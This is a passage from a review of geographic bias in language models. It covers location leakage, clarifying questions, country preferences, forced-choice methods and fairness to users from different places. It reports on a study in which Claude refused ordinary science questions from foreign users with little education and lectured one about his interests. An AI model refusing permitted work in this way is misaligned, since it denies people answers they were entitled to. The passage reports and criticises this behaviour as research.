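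The method probably misses some leakage. The program searched for the country's name or any word in it longer than three letters, so a film plot set in Sydney would not count for Australia unless the response also named the country. The search could also produce false matches, such as "south" for South Africa, but the very low baseline shows that these were rare.

The system prompt may have encouraged leakage with its instruction to "avoid being generic", since mentioning the user's country is an easy way to follow it. A prompt that gave the location but limited its use to questions about local services might lead to much less leakage.

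Col and Chan also replaced the country with the word "Unknown". Llama's leakage rate was then between 0.48% and 2.86%, up to 72 times the baseline, and they conclude that the mere presence of a user profile makes a model write about places. In some responses, Llama did treat the word as a place, with phrases like "in the kingdom of Unknown". But the factor of 72 means little, because the program counted any response that contained "unknown", a common English word, while the baseline counted the names of countries. A fair comparison would need the frequency of "unknown" in responses written without the placeholder.

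Further training on neutral responses did not help. Leakage went from 13.74% to 13.56% in Llama and from 12.80% to 12.88% in Qwen, and neither change was statistically significant. Col and Chan infer that the problem is built into the models during pretraining, though the experiment rules out only one fairly light method of retraining.

Models overuse other personal details in much the same way. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes responses that add the user's job or mood to a standard definition without making it more informative. In *OP-Bench* (2026), models with a stored memory of the user attended considerably more to that memory than to the question, even after a correction for length. Location leakage may therefore have less to do with geography than with a general tendency to use whatever information is in the prompt.

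Col and Chan acknowledge that users often want localised responses and that it is hard to say when leakage is an error. An Australian who asks for the plot of an action film may be glad to get one set in Sydney. Without the user's location, the model might have set it in Los Angeles, which would be no more neutral. The study searched only for the user's own country, so it doesn't show whether the location replaced an American setting or added a place to a response that would not have had one.

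### Whether to assume, ask or list

A model can deal with a missing country by assuming one, asking for it, or listing the answers for several. The choice depends partly on how much a wrong guess would cost. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) reviews research that values a question by how much the reply improves the result, and weighs this against the cost of asking. In a simple version, let p be the probability that the guessed country is right, C the cost to the user of a wrong answer, and a the cost of a clarifying question. Asking is better than guessing if

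(1 − p) × C > a

If a model assigns a 90% probability to one country and a wrong guess would waste an hour of the user's time, guessing loses six minutes on average, so a clarifying question that takes ten seconds is worthwhile. If the user only wants a name for a character in a story, a wrong guess does almost no harm. A biased default distorts the probability used in this decision. A model that overestimates how many of its users are American will guess too often, and users elsewhere will be harmed by the wrong guesses.

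OpenAI took a similar approach in the version of its published model rules that *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces. Under those rules, the model had to weigh the downsides of a wrong assumption against those of asking. Unless the risk was too high or the request too unclear, it should normally "take a stab" at an answer and mention what further information would help.

A model cannot practically ask about every missing detail. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,580 requests from datasets used to test chatbots. Three models agreed that 1,881 of them needed more context, and generated an average of more than nine useful follow-up questions for each. Location was only one of the missing details. But GPT-4o declined to answer too often, 64% of the time, when Veselovsky and colleagues asked it to choose between cities without naming a country.

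In practice, models more often ask too few clarifying questions than too many. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that they recognise ambiguous questions but rarely ask for clarification, and that they ask even less often when they have retrieved documents. Web search may therefore make a wrong default harder to notice, because the model can find a clear, well-sourced answer for the wrong country.

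A model that finds several answers may not list them all. Östling and Kurfalı (2026), in *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, hid two contradictory statements, for example about who ran a company, in collections of news articles. GPT-5.2 gave only one of the two names in all 2,400 queries on the shorter collections. The prompt had asked for only a name, but most contradictions still went unmentioned when the researchers removed that instruction. The models also tended to choose the statement written in the language of the question, which would be unhelpful for someone asking in Chinese about life in Germany.

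For questions about rules and public services, Wang and Suresh recommend that the model ask for the user's location or give a short answer that covers several countries. They warn that too many questions could burden newcomers who don't yet know the local terms. If the model assumes a country, it should name that country at the start of its answer so that the user can easily correct a wrong assumption. Otherwise, someone who has just moved may accept another country's tax deadline as correct.

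The emergency number is harder, because a wrong answer and a delay can both do serious harm. Listing numbers with their countries and then asking where the user is would probably be better than only guessing or only asking. OpenAI's *Crisis helpline support in ChatGPT* comes close to this by giving the American crisis line to readers in the United States and then addressing readers elsewhere. This is sensible for an English page, although it is fair to ask why the United States comes first. LocQA would count a similar answer in another language as American bias.

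Knowing the user's location doesn't always establish which country a question is about, either. A Kenyan on holiday in France who asks for the emergency number needs the French one, but if she asks when the tax year ends, she probably means Kenya's. A profile that lists her location as France would help the model answer the first question but mislead it on the second.

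## Rating or siding with a country, as distinct from naming it often

Rating a country higher than others, or taking its side in a dispute, is an evaluative preference, which counting names or default answers cannot detect. For example, a chatbot could set half of its spy stories in Russia and make every Russian in them a villain. Russia would be over-represented by almost any baseline, but hardly anyone would say the chatbot sided with Russia.

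An evaluative preference may be justified. For example, a model is right to rate Norway above North Korea for press freedom. Researchers look for unjustified preferences by using questions where the country's name should make no difference, or where no answer is correct.

### Harsh judgements of powerful countries

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) used questions where the country's name should make no difference. They had GPT-5.1 write about 1,000 sentences for each of four tasks, with a gap for the country, and filled the gap with each of 228 countries and territories. In the task on international law, the model being tested labels each violation "ordinary breach" or "serious violation". One sentence describes a country that breaks a convention by restricting the role of minorities in government. Because the sentence contains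 all the evidence, the label should be the same for Sweden as for Algeria.

For country e and sentence s, the raw score is

score(e, s) = 2 × P(ordinary breach) + 1 × P(serious violation)

The researchers take each country's score for that sentence, subtract the average across all countries, and divide by the standard deviation. In an invented example, the average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 0.1. If a model gives "ordinary breach" a probability of 70% for Iceland and 40% for the United States, the raw scores are 1.7 and 1.4, and the final scores are +2 and −1.

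Across 16 open models and three languages, the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom got harsher labels than average for the same conduct, while Ukraine and Taiwan got milder ones. Every sentence in the task already describes a violation, so the labels only grade how serious it is. The paper nevertheless describes the result as an association with a higher probability of breaking the law.

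All four harshly judged countries were among the ten named most often in the text that Faisal and Anastasopoulos generated with GPT-2, and also in the text they generated with BLOOM. Sweden was in neither top ten, yet had the highest average score over the four tasks (+0.62). North Korea had the lowest (−1.26). The preference also depends on the question. Israel averaged about +0.15 on credibility, humanitarian resilience and general sentiment, but −0.43 on international law.

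Some of the harshness may be reasonable, since a violation by a country with a large army or population can affect more people. Elbouanani and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may reflect knowledge of the world as well as unfairness. But relying on the name seems to go with lower accuracy. On the credibility task, the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.16 lower for North Korea than the average.

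Models can rate a country highly even if they rarely name it. *Utility Engineering* (2025) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o chose between outcomes such as saving different numbers of lives in different countries. The researchers used many such choices to work out how many lives in one country the model treated as equal to a given number in another. Its choices ranked lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China well above lives in the United States. Pakistan is one of the five countries in the erasure sets of all ten models that Schwöbel and colleagues tested.

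### Twenty million comparisons

Another large study used questions that mostly have no correct answer. For *The silicon gaze*, Kerche, Zook and Graham (2026) sent 20.3 million queries to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, between March and May 2025. Each query asked which of two places had more of some quality, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The researchers also instructed the model to pick one and reply with only its name.

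The researchers used 311 such comparisons, from safety and bread to beauty and intelligence. They applied them to 197 countries, and to states, cities and neighbourhoods in a few countries. They ran each pair in both orders, so comparing the 197 countries took 197 × 196 = 38,612 queries per comparison, or about 12 million across all 311. A country gained a point for each rival it beat in both orders, lost a point for each that beat it in both, and got nothing for a split result, so scores could run from 196 to −196.

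Kerche and Graham (2026) report in *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* that ChatGPT tended to pick the United States, western Europe and parts of east Asia as "better", "smarter" or "happier". It tended to rank African and Middle Eastern countries lowest, along with some in Asia and Latin America. For "smarter", it put every high-income country in the top group and Chad last. When it compared neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio de Janeiro for the beauty of their residents, it favoured areas with more white or affluent people.

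This pattern had exceptions. Iran came first for poetry and Costa Rica for "vibes", and Brazil and Nigeria scored highly for music. Kerche and colleagues sort the results into five overlapping types of bias. In the table, "frequency" means how much training text there is about a place, and "judgement" means how the model rates it.

| Type | What happens | Example | Frequency or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
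| Availability | The training text covers some places far more than others | France first and much of Africa low for "artsy" people | Frequency |
| Pattern | The model repeats the descriptions that most often accompany a place's name | Rich countries high for "smarter" | Both |
| Averaging | The model reduces varied sources to one simple picture | Iran first for poetry | Judgement |
| Trope | The model repeats a familiar stereotype | North Korea first for stinginess | Judgement |
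| Proxy | The model relies on something measurable in place of the quality in question | The United States and Israel high for entrepreneurial spirit, perhaps because of their many start-ups | Judgement |

Only availability bias is purely about how often a place appears in the training text. Pattern bias depends on how often a place appears with a particular description. For example, "Paris" could be common in the training text even if "beautiful Paris" is rare.

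Geographic favouritism in Faisal and Anastasopoulos's sense concerns how often the model names a country, so even availability bias, which concerns the training text, does not count as favouritism. The experiment could not have measured favouritism, because every country appears in exactly 392 questions per comparison and the results therefore don't show which countries the model would bring up by itself.

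The typology is more useful for suggesting explanations than for testing them. Kerche and colleagues attribute many African countries' low scores for artistic people partly to a lack of accessible text, and Iran's first place for poetry to a lack of varied text, which lets one famous tradition dominate. Both explanations are plausible, but the theory is hard to refute if scarce text can move a country either up or down. The researchers had no access to the training text and describe their classification as interpretive. They regard these biases as built into the technology rather than as faults to be corrected.

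### Geographic bias as an error in prediction

In an earlier study of ratings, *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024), Manvi, Khanna and colleagues define geographic bias as "systemic errors in geospatial predictions", which differs from its meaning in Faisal and Anastasopoulos's paper. They gave five models the coordinates, address and surroundings of about 2,000 places, asked for ratings from 0.0 to 9.9 on topics such as population density, and compared the ratings with real data. The models were fairly accurate overall but tended to rank places in Africa and India too low for population density.

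Such an error differs from both favouritism and an evaluative preference. A model can underestimate how crowded Lagos is without rating the city lower or naming Nigeria too rarely. It can also name France in every story without making an error about France.

The definition comes closer to evaluative preference on topics such as the intelligence, morality and attractiveness of a place's residents. No data exist for these, so Manvi and colleagues treat any ratings that are not constant or random as biased. Their score is

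bias = ρ × MAD × a²

where ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and a chosen quantity, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions the model answers. They chose infant survival, as a sign of how well off a place is. With a correlation of 0.5 and an average distance of 1, a model that always answers scores 0.5, and one that answers half the time scores 0.125. Averaged over five topics, Gemini Pro scored 0.54 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.10. Developers have long since replaced both models, but the direction of the bias, towards places with better living conditions, matches what Kerche and colleagues found for "smarter" a year later.

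### Taking sides before and after post-training

Ratings like these don't show at which stage of training a preference arises. To investigate this, Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent of Duke University compared seven base models with their post-trained versions in *It's the humans, not the data*. The models all had between seven and nine billion parameters, and three came from Western developers (Mistral, Meta and Google) and four from Chinese ones.

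The models read short accounts of disputes between two countries. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and B shoots it down. A blames a navigation error, while B says the incursion was deliberate. The models had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, in a separate question, which acted less justifiably. A model that favours one country should switch its answer between the two questions, but one that picks "A" regardless of the question will not. Bladon and Bent started with 79 scenarios and kept the 31 in which most models switched. They ran these with all 28 possible pairs of eight countries, in English, French and Chinese.

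They measured preference in log-odds:

preference for China = ln( P(answer for China) / P(answer for the other country) )

Zero means the two answers are equally likely, +1 means odds of 2.7 to 1 for China, and +2.91 means about 18 to 1. The table gives the English results for the Chinese developers' models.

| Model | Base | Post-trained | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
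| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Post-training therefore moved six of the seven models towards what Bladon and Bent count as their developer's side.

Qwen is the only model that ended up clearly favouring China. Telling it to answer as neutrally as possible reduced the preference by about half. It also rated the Chinese-sounding "Zhaodong" highest and the English-sounding "Bretherland" lowest among invented countries, so the preference does not depend on facts about China.

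The evidence that models move towards their developers is weaker. If each shift were equally likely to go either way, at least six of seven would go in the predicted direction about 6% of the time. Counting equally lopsided results in the opposite direction doubles this to a two-sided p-value of 0.125, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A test that also accounts for the sizes of the shifts gives 0.032.

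"The developer's side" also has a narrow meaning here, because the count is based only on whether a model moved for or against China. The model from Mistral, a French company, counts as moving to its developer's side because it turned against China. But in English the post-trained model was unfavourable to France (−1.46), and it became favourable only in French (+0.45). The three Western models were also least hostile to China when the other country was the United States, which one would not expect if the two American models were siding with their home country.

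To check their results, Bladon and Bent had the post-trained models explain their reasoning in a sentence or two before choosing, which gives the kind of answer people read. The direction of the log-odds stayed the same for six of the seven models. But Qwen's preference, the most striking in the study, fell from 2.91 to 0.84, and its final choices were split almost evenly between China and the other country, apparently because it tended to pick the same letter whichever country the letter stood for.

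The base models may also have preferences that the questions failed to bring out. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%. The other six gave them at least 99%, so their figures are easier to interpret, but a multiple-choice question could still miss a preference that would appear in a news story. Bladon and Bent accept this possibility. They did not test large or closed models, and their scenarios leave out subjects like Taiwan and Tiananmen Square, on which Chinese developers' preferences are strongest.

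### Mentions and judgements in the training text

Despite its title, *It's the humans, not the data* is compatible with the finding that GPT-NeoX's country probabilities closely follow the mentions in its training text. Bladon and Bent's prompts always name both countries, so it hardly matters which one the model would have named by itself. A base model could make France twenty times as likely as Indonesia after "I live in" and still give each of them 50% when asked which was right to shoot down an aircraft. A count of mentions also doesn't measure approval, since the 441 million mentions of China in OLMo-2's training text must include praise, criticism and a lot of neutral text, such as shipping addresses.

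Researchers disagree over whether pretraining also creates evaluative preferences. In Elbouanani and colleagues' tests, base models had the same preferences as post-trained ones, such as favouring rich Western countries. They report stronger preferences in the base models, with an average size of 0.432 compared with 0.346. These figures are doubtful because the paper also gives them for a different quantity, the variation between languages, and the effect is negligible by the paper's own scale. However, a separate comparison of two Qwen3 base models with their post-trained versions points the same way.

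The choice of countries may explain part of the conflict. Elbouanani and colleagues included North Korea, Syria and the Gaza Strip, and web text about these places is full of bad news. Bladon and Bent used only eight countries, of which Venezuela was the most troubled. A base model could have strong associations with Syria but none strong enough to decide between China and Canada.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), provides more direct evidence that pretraining matters. They found that commercial models answer more positively about China's institutions and leaders in Chinese than in English. Across countries, they also found that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though this is only a correlation. As Chupilkin (2026) recounts in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages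 in Large Language Models*, Waight and colleagues also found Chinese state-coordinated media in training collections and showed that further pretraining on such material can change a model's answers. "Not the data" is therefore too strong, since both post-training and pretraining text can create a preference.

Chupilkin tested three recent models, GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on the war in Ukraine. The models scored their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. Their balance, which can range from −100 to 100, is their average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus their average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones. The models leaned towards Ukraine in every language, but to different degrees. The balance was −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic.

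Chupilkin suggests that wartime propaganda in the training text may explain the differences, but notes that the study does not trace any such propaganda. A simpler possibility for languages like Sango is that a model that handles the language poorly gives middling scores to both kinds of statement, which would bring the balance closer to zero without any bias towards Russia.

### Home countries and their leaders

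Whether a model favours its home country depends partly on the comparison used. For *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) had models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI rate six leaders in March 2025, from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable) on four areas of policy. They distinguish absolute bias, which compares one model's ratings of different leaders, from relative bias, which compares different models' ratings of the same leader.

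DeepSeek's model rated Xi Jinping higher than the three Western models did, so it had a relative bias towards its own country's leader. But it consistently rated Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi, so it had no absolute bias towards Xi. Among countries and regions, it rated Taiwan and Japan highest. Mistral's model did not rate Macron higher than the other models did. xAI's model was very favourable to Volodymyr Zelenskyy, contrary to the views that the company's owner, Elon Musk, expressed at the time.

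A model's rating of a leader is an imperfect guide to its preference between countries. All four models rated Joe Biden positively and Donald Trump negatively, although both have led the United States. DeepSeek's ratings of Xi and of China also rose when the questions were in Chinese. Chang and colleagues think that both the training text and rules added by the developer could be responsible. Before answering, DeepSeek's model produced intermediate reasoning that mentioned avoiding sensitive topics such as Xinjiang and Hong Kong.

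*PowerBench* (2026) tests behaviour rather than stated opinions. It measures how often 24 models refuse requests that would shift power, and whether this changes when the user's and target's countries are swapped. The models were more biased than chance would explain, but the bias did not depend on who developed them. American and Chinese models leaned the same way in every type of request. Together with Bladon and Bent's uneven results, this makes it doubtful that models generally side with their developer's country, although Qwen 2.5 does in one kind of test.

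### What a forced choice can show

Many of these studies make a model choose between two countries, and some scores are little more than a count of how often it complies. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gave ten models 100 questions with no basis for an answer, such as which of two equally talented football teams, Spain or India, would win a final. Many of the questions demanded a single word. The score is

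score = 10 × (number of questions − number of "unknown" responses) / number of questions

where "unknown" covers any response that declines to choose. GPT-3.5 had the highest score, 9.5, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the lowest, 2.5.

The score doesn't depend on which country the model chooses. A model that picked Spain and India equally often and never declined would score 10, while one that declined three questions in four and picked the European country in the rest would score 2.5. The scores therefore measure how often a model chooses, not whether it prefers a region. The paper presents them as a screening tool and an upper bound on this kind of bias. The researchers collected the answers between July and September 2024, so the scores apply to models that are now several generations old.

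Allowing a neutral answer can make a ranking disappear. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) retested GPT-4o's valuation of lives in different countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. The model chose the middle option for every pair of countries. When the researchers removed that option, a ranking appeared. The ranking may be an artefact of the forced choice, or the model may have a real lean that it doesn't express when a neutral answer is available. The results fit both explanations, though *Utility Engineering* favours the second.

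Forced choices also make slight preferences look large. Kerche and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini at a temperature of 0.1, which raises the ratio between two probabilities to the tenth power. If the model gave Germany a probability of 55% and Brazil 45%, it would answer "Germany" about 88% of the time. A country could therefore beat nearly all its rivals even if the model preferred it only very slightly. Bladon and Bent avoid this problem by measuring the probabilities directly, as log-odds.

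The choices also do not always form a consistent ranking. Kerche and colleagues found that a model could pick A over B and B over C but not A over C. Changing the question can even reverse which countries models favour overall. *Need or Reputation?* (2026) made models choose between countries in gatekeeping decisions. GPT, Gemini and Claude mostly picked countries in the global South, while Gemma and Llama mostly picked those in the North. A model might well rate people in rich countries as smarter and still give a scarce opportunity to someone from a poorer one.

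A forced choice is most useful for comparing two versions of a model under identical conditions, as Bladon and Bent did, or for testing a model that will have to make such choices in practice. A program that labels each reported treaty violation as ordinary or serious cannot answer "no preference", so Elbouanani and colleagues' results are relevant to it. Forced choices are a poorer guide to how a model behaves in ordinary conversation. When Kerche and colleagues asked ChatGPT on its public website for the best country in the world, it gave a long answer with several criteria instead of choosing one, though the countries it listed were all rich and mostly Western.

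## Geographic fairness: whether the model serves users of every origin

Geographic fairness concerns how useful a model is to people from different places. A chatbot could name countries in sensible proportions and take no side between them, yet still be more useful to people in Canada than to people in Uganda. In the appendix to their 2022 paper, Faisal and Anastasopoulos argue that a model's "overall system utility" should be "equitable according to the needs of the intended users", whatever the users' demographic and geographic origin.

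### The terms of the definition

System utility is how useful a model's output is to the person who asked for it. This is broader than accuracy. A correct account of American tax law does not help someone filing a return in Canada, and a correct answer in a language the user can barely read is of little use.

"Origin" could mean where someone was born, grew up, lives or holds citizenship, and these differ for a Syrian engineer in Berlin. A chatbot usually has no direct information about any of them and can only respond to clues, such as the user's language, a place mentioned in the question or a stored profile.

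The demand covers only a model's "intended users." In their introduction, Faisal and Anastasopoulos ask that a model work evenly for all speakers of the languages that make up most of its training text. By that standard, a model trained mainly on English should serve English speakers in Lagos and Boston equally well, but need not serve someone who speaks only Amharic. A developer could also meet the demand by counting fewer people as intended users.

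"Needs" can mean the kind of output people want, as with the Spanish speaker in Peru who needs text about Peru. It can also mean how much depends on the output. A nurse with no specialist within 200 kilometres needs a good answer more than a nurse with a specialist down the corridor does.

The appendix also defines geographic fairness as ensuring that favouritism does not overshadow users' "geographic characteristics". Read literally, this makes any model with geographic favouritism unfair, even if it serves everyone equally well. Defining fairness by utility alone is more useful, because researchers can then test whether favouritism makes a model less useful to anyone.

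### The person asking and the people described

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2025), uses "first-person fairness" to mean fairness towards the user in the conversation. Older research on algorithmic fairness mostly concerned institutional decisions, such as screening CVs, where the employer uses the system and the applicant is only its subject. When a chatbot helps someone write a CV, the applicant is the user. Eloundou and colleagues test first-person fairness by changing the user's name, keeping the request the same and comparing the responses.

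Geographic fairness concerns how a model treats its users. Many tests of geographic bias involve no user and vary only the place in the question. How well a model serves users from a place can differ from how well it answers questions about that place. If a student in Oslo gets a poor answer about Ugandan history, the model has failed a Norwegian user, although Ugandans may also suffer if the student repeats the mistakes. The model treats a student in Kampala unfairly if it gives him a worse explanation of algebra because of how he writes English, even though it has got nothing wrong about Uganda.

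### Three meanings of "equitable"

"Equitable" could mean that every group gets the same utility, that the worst-served group gets as much as possible, or that each group gets utility according to its need. Faisal and Anastasopoulos do not choose among these meanings. Their introduction suggests equal utility, while their appendix mentions needs.

The choice of rule matters because it can change which system a developer should release. Suppose a developer can release one of three chatbots, X, Y or Z, to user groups A, B and C. The table gives invented figures for the average usefulness of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

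| System | Group A | Group B | Group C | Gap between best and worst served | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.57 |
| Z | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.80 |

Under the rule of equal utility, Y is the best choice because it has the smallest gap. But Y is worse than X for A and B and no better for C, and it is worse than Z for all three groups. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection. Someone who followed only the equal-utility rule would even choose a chatbot that was useless to everyone, because its gap would be zero.

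The worst-off rule ranks systems by the lowest figure in each row, so Z comes first, with 0.60 for group C. X and Y tie unless ties go to the system that does more for the next-worst group, which would be X. The rule can also favour a system that gives the worst-off group slightly more and other groups much less. A fourth chatbot that gave every group 0.61 would rank above Z, although A would lose 0.34 and B 0.24 for C to gain 0.01.

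To apply the rule about need, the developer has to say how much each group needs. Suppose group C lives far from doctors and lawyers and asks the chatbot things that other people would ask a professional. If A and B need a utility of at least 0.55 and C needs at least 0.60, only Z is good enough for everyone. But "in line with need" could also mean in proportion to it, so that if C's need is twice that of A or B, C should get twice as much utility. None of the systems comes close to this. Y is the nearest, but only because it gives A and B so little, so the proportional version has the same flaw as equal utility.

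The case for equality is stronger when users compete. If people in groups A and C use the chatbot to apply for the same scholarships, applicants in C might prefer Y to Z, because Y would worsen their rivals' letters more than their own. In most uses, people don't compete. For example, nobody in Kampala benefits when someone in Oslo gets a worse answer about a dosage.

A gap is still worth measuring because it shows where a system could improve. But a gap can also shrink because a new model does worse for the group that used to score highest, so each group's score matters as well as the difference.

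### Answers to users from different countries

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested whether GPT-4, Claude Opus and the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 answer the same question differently depending on who asks it. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from science exams and 817 about common misconceptions, and put a short biography of the user before each one. The right answers do not depend on the user's country, so any difference in a model's answers between biographies must come from how it responds to the user.

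To compare countries, the researchers adapted the online biographies of real doctoral students and changed the names and universities to American, Chinese or Iranian ones. They also wrote biographies of people with little education from the same countries. The table shows the percentage of questions that Claude answered correctly, averaged over a male and a female version of each biography.

| User's country | Science, doctoral student | Misconceptions, doctoral student | Science, little education | Misconceptions, little education |
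|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 95.1 | 79.7 | 92.0 | 74.6 |
| China | 95.5 | 81.6 | 83.8 | 73.2 |
| Iran | 92.1 | 74.1 | 80.0 | 73.6 |

Without a biography, Claude answered 95.6% of the science questions and 78.2% of the questions about misconceptions correctly. Among doctoral students, only the Iranians got worse answers, and the Chinese got slightly better answers than the Americans. Among people with little education, the Iranians and the Chinese got much worse answers to the science questions than the Americans did, but country made almost no difference to the questions about misconceptions.

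GPT-4 and Llama showed essentially no differences between countries for doctoral students. Both did worse on science for users with little education, but the drop was similar for all three countries (13 to 15 percentage points for Llama). Poole-Dayan and colleagues conclude that the models underperform for users from outside the United States. Their results support this for Claude, mainly with Iranian users and with foreign users who have little education, but are too uneven to support it for foreign users in general.

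Education and country had the largest effect in combination. In another experiment, the researchers used American and Iranian biographies with matching hobbies and similar wording to vary education separately. Claude answered 94.1% of the science questions correctly for the educated American and 94.8% for the educated Iranian. For the users with little education, the figures were 91.7% for the American and 69.3% for the Iranian.

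Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from foreign users with little education, compared with 3.0% from Americans with little education and 3.6% when there was no biography. For example, it would not tell a Russian villager which type of bomb releases much of its energy as heat, but answered "nuclear" when there was no biography. When a villager asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude objected that this had nothing to do with his interests, such as fishing and folk music.

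Some of the worst answers look like role play. When asked how to beat inflation, Claude replied in the voice of a villager: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The biographies are written in the first person, so Claude may have taken them as characters to imitate. A real user would be served just as badly, but the cause would be a misreading of the prompt rather than a low opinion of the user. Role play can't explain the refusals that address the user directly and mention his life in the village.

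The refusal figures also reflect several traits at once. The villager, Alexei, is Russian, has had little schooling and writes in broken English, so his nationality may not be the cause of the refusals. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that a language model generated many of the biographies and that these contain stereotypes. They also picked countries they expected the models to treat differently, so the results are a poor guide to how models treat users from the average country. In ordinary use, few people introduce themselves before asking a question, although a chatbot with memory may have similar details from earlier conversations.

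Poole-Dayan and colleagues published the paper at a conference in March 2026 with the same conclusions. The three models date from 2023 and 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

### Users who write imperfect English

Most users reveal their origin through their language rather than a biography. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) studied how the quality of a user's English affects the answer. They took real requests that people had written to chatbots in Chinese, all for writing tasks such as drafting a message, summarising or editing. A language model then translated each request into English several times, at different levels of English skill.

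The levels came from a scheme that teachers use to grade essays by learners of English. It gives separate scores from 1 to 4 for content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar, and mechanics such as spelling and punctuation. A translation might therefore have rich vocabulary but poor spelling. This produced 190,911 versions, and 34 open models answered a random sample of 5,000. Another model rated the answers from 1 to 5, using a clean translation of the original request as a reference.

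Answers improved by 0.04 to 0.14 points for each step up in one aspect of the user's English, depending on the aspect. Going from the lowest to the highest level takes three steps, so the most influential aspect could make a difference of about 0.42 points. That is twice the improvement from making a model ten times larger, which was about 0.21 points.

The models mostly did not copy spelling and grammar mistakes into their answers, but requests with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary got answers that were weaker in the same ways. This is a particular problem in writing tasks, because someone may be using the chatbot to make up for limited English.

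Not all of this is unequal treatment. The instructions for the lowest content level called for vague, off-topic or insufficient ideas, and any assistant would struggle with such a request. Human raters gave 100 translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving meaning, so some information was lost. The effect of mechanics is better evidence of unfairness, since a misspelled request usually means the same thing as a correctly spelled one. The effects of mechanics, content and vocabulary all remained when Zhou and colleagues compared pairs of requests with similar meanings. But better grammar was associated with slightly worse answers in that comparison, which is hard to explain.

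The ratings are also imprecise. The model's scores correlated at 0.55 with the average of two human raters' scores, although the imprecision matters less for an average over many answers than for a single answer.

No learners of English wrote these requests. The original language was always Chinese, and people whose first language is Arabic or Portuguese make different mistakes. The experiment compares good English with poor English, so it also doesn't show whether a Chinese speaker would do better writing in Chinese. Fluency is only loosely related to origin, since many native speakers spell badly and a Nigerian lawyer may write better English than most Americans.

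### What models know about each country

Studies of places are more common than studies of users, partly because a study of places needs only a list of questions and answers. An early example is WorldBench, a 2024 test of economic and social statistics. It found large differences between regions, according to Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) in *TiEBe*. Their own test covers news events from 2015 to April 2025 in 22 countries. They took the events from Wikipedia's yearly pages for each country and used a language model to turn the cited news reports into questions.

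All nine models did worse on some countries than others. For 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, for countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Part of this could come from recent events missing from some models' training data. When Almeida and colleagues counted only events before 2023, nine countries were still at least 20 points behind the United States.

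Accuracy rose with a country's economic output (rank correlation 0.73) but hardly at all with its population (0.15). Asking in the country's own language instead of English changed the average score by less than three points for ten of the 16 countries tested in both languages. The exceptions included Ethiopia and Papua New Guinea, where accuracy fell sharply in Amharic and Tok Pisin. People who speak only these languages are therefore at a double disadvantage, because the models are less accurate about their country even in English and less accurate still in their language.

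The size of the gaps is less certain than their existence. The questions may not be equally hard across countries, since an event listed on a yearly page for the United States has often been in the news worldwide. Some countries also have very few questions. Only 62 cover Congolese events before 2023, and half of those are French translations of the other half. With 31 different questions, a single model's measured accuracy could easily be off by ten points or more.

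### Checking claims from different regions

Fact-checking is closer to what residents might want from a chatbot, since many false claims circulate locally. For *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions*, Coelho, Mirza and colleagues (2025) collected 100 statements from each of six regions, half true and half false. Three models labelled each statement true, false or unclear under three conditions: without outside sources, with a Wikipedia search tool, and with the article the statement came from.

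The table shows the percentage of correct labels. Here, the Global North means North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region, although the Asia-Pacific also includes poorer countries. The Global South means Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

| Model | Information available | Global North | Global South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Memory only | 74.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |
| GPT-4o | Wikipedia | 42.3 | 23.3 | 19.0 |
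| GPT-4o | The right article | 99.7 | 97.7 | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Memory only | 92.0 | 77.7 | 14.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Wikipedia | 63.0 | 34.0 | 29.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | The right article | 99.0 | 98.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | Memory only | 89.0 | 75.3 | 13.7 |
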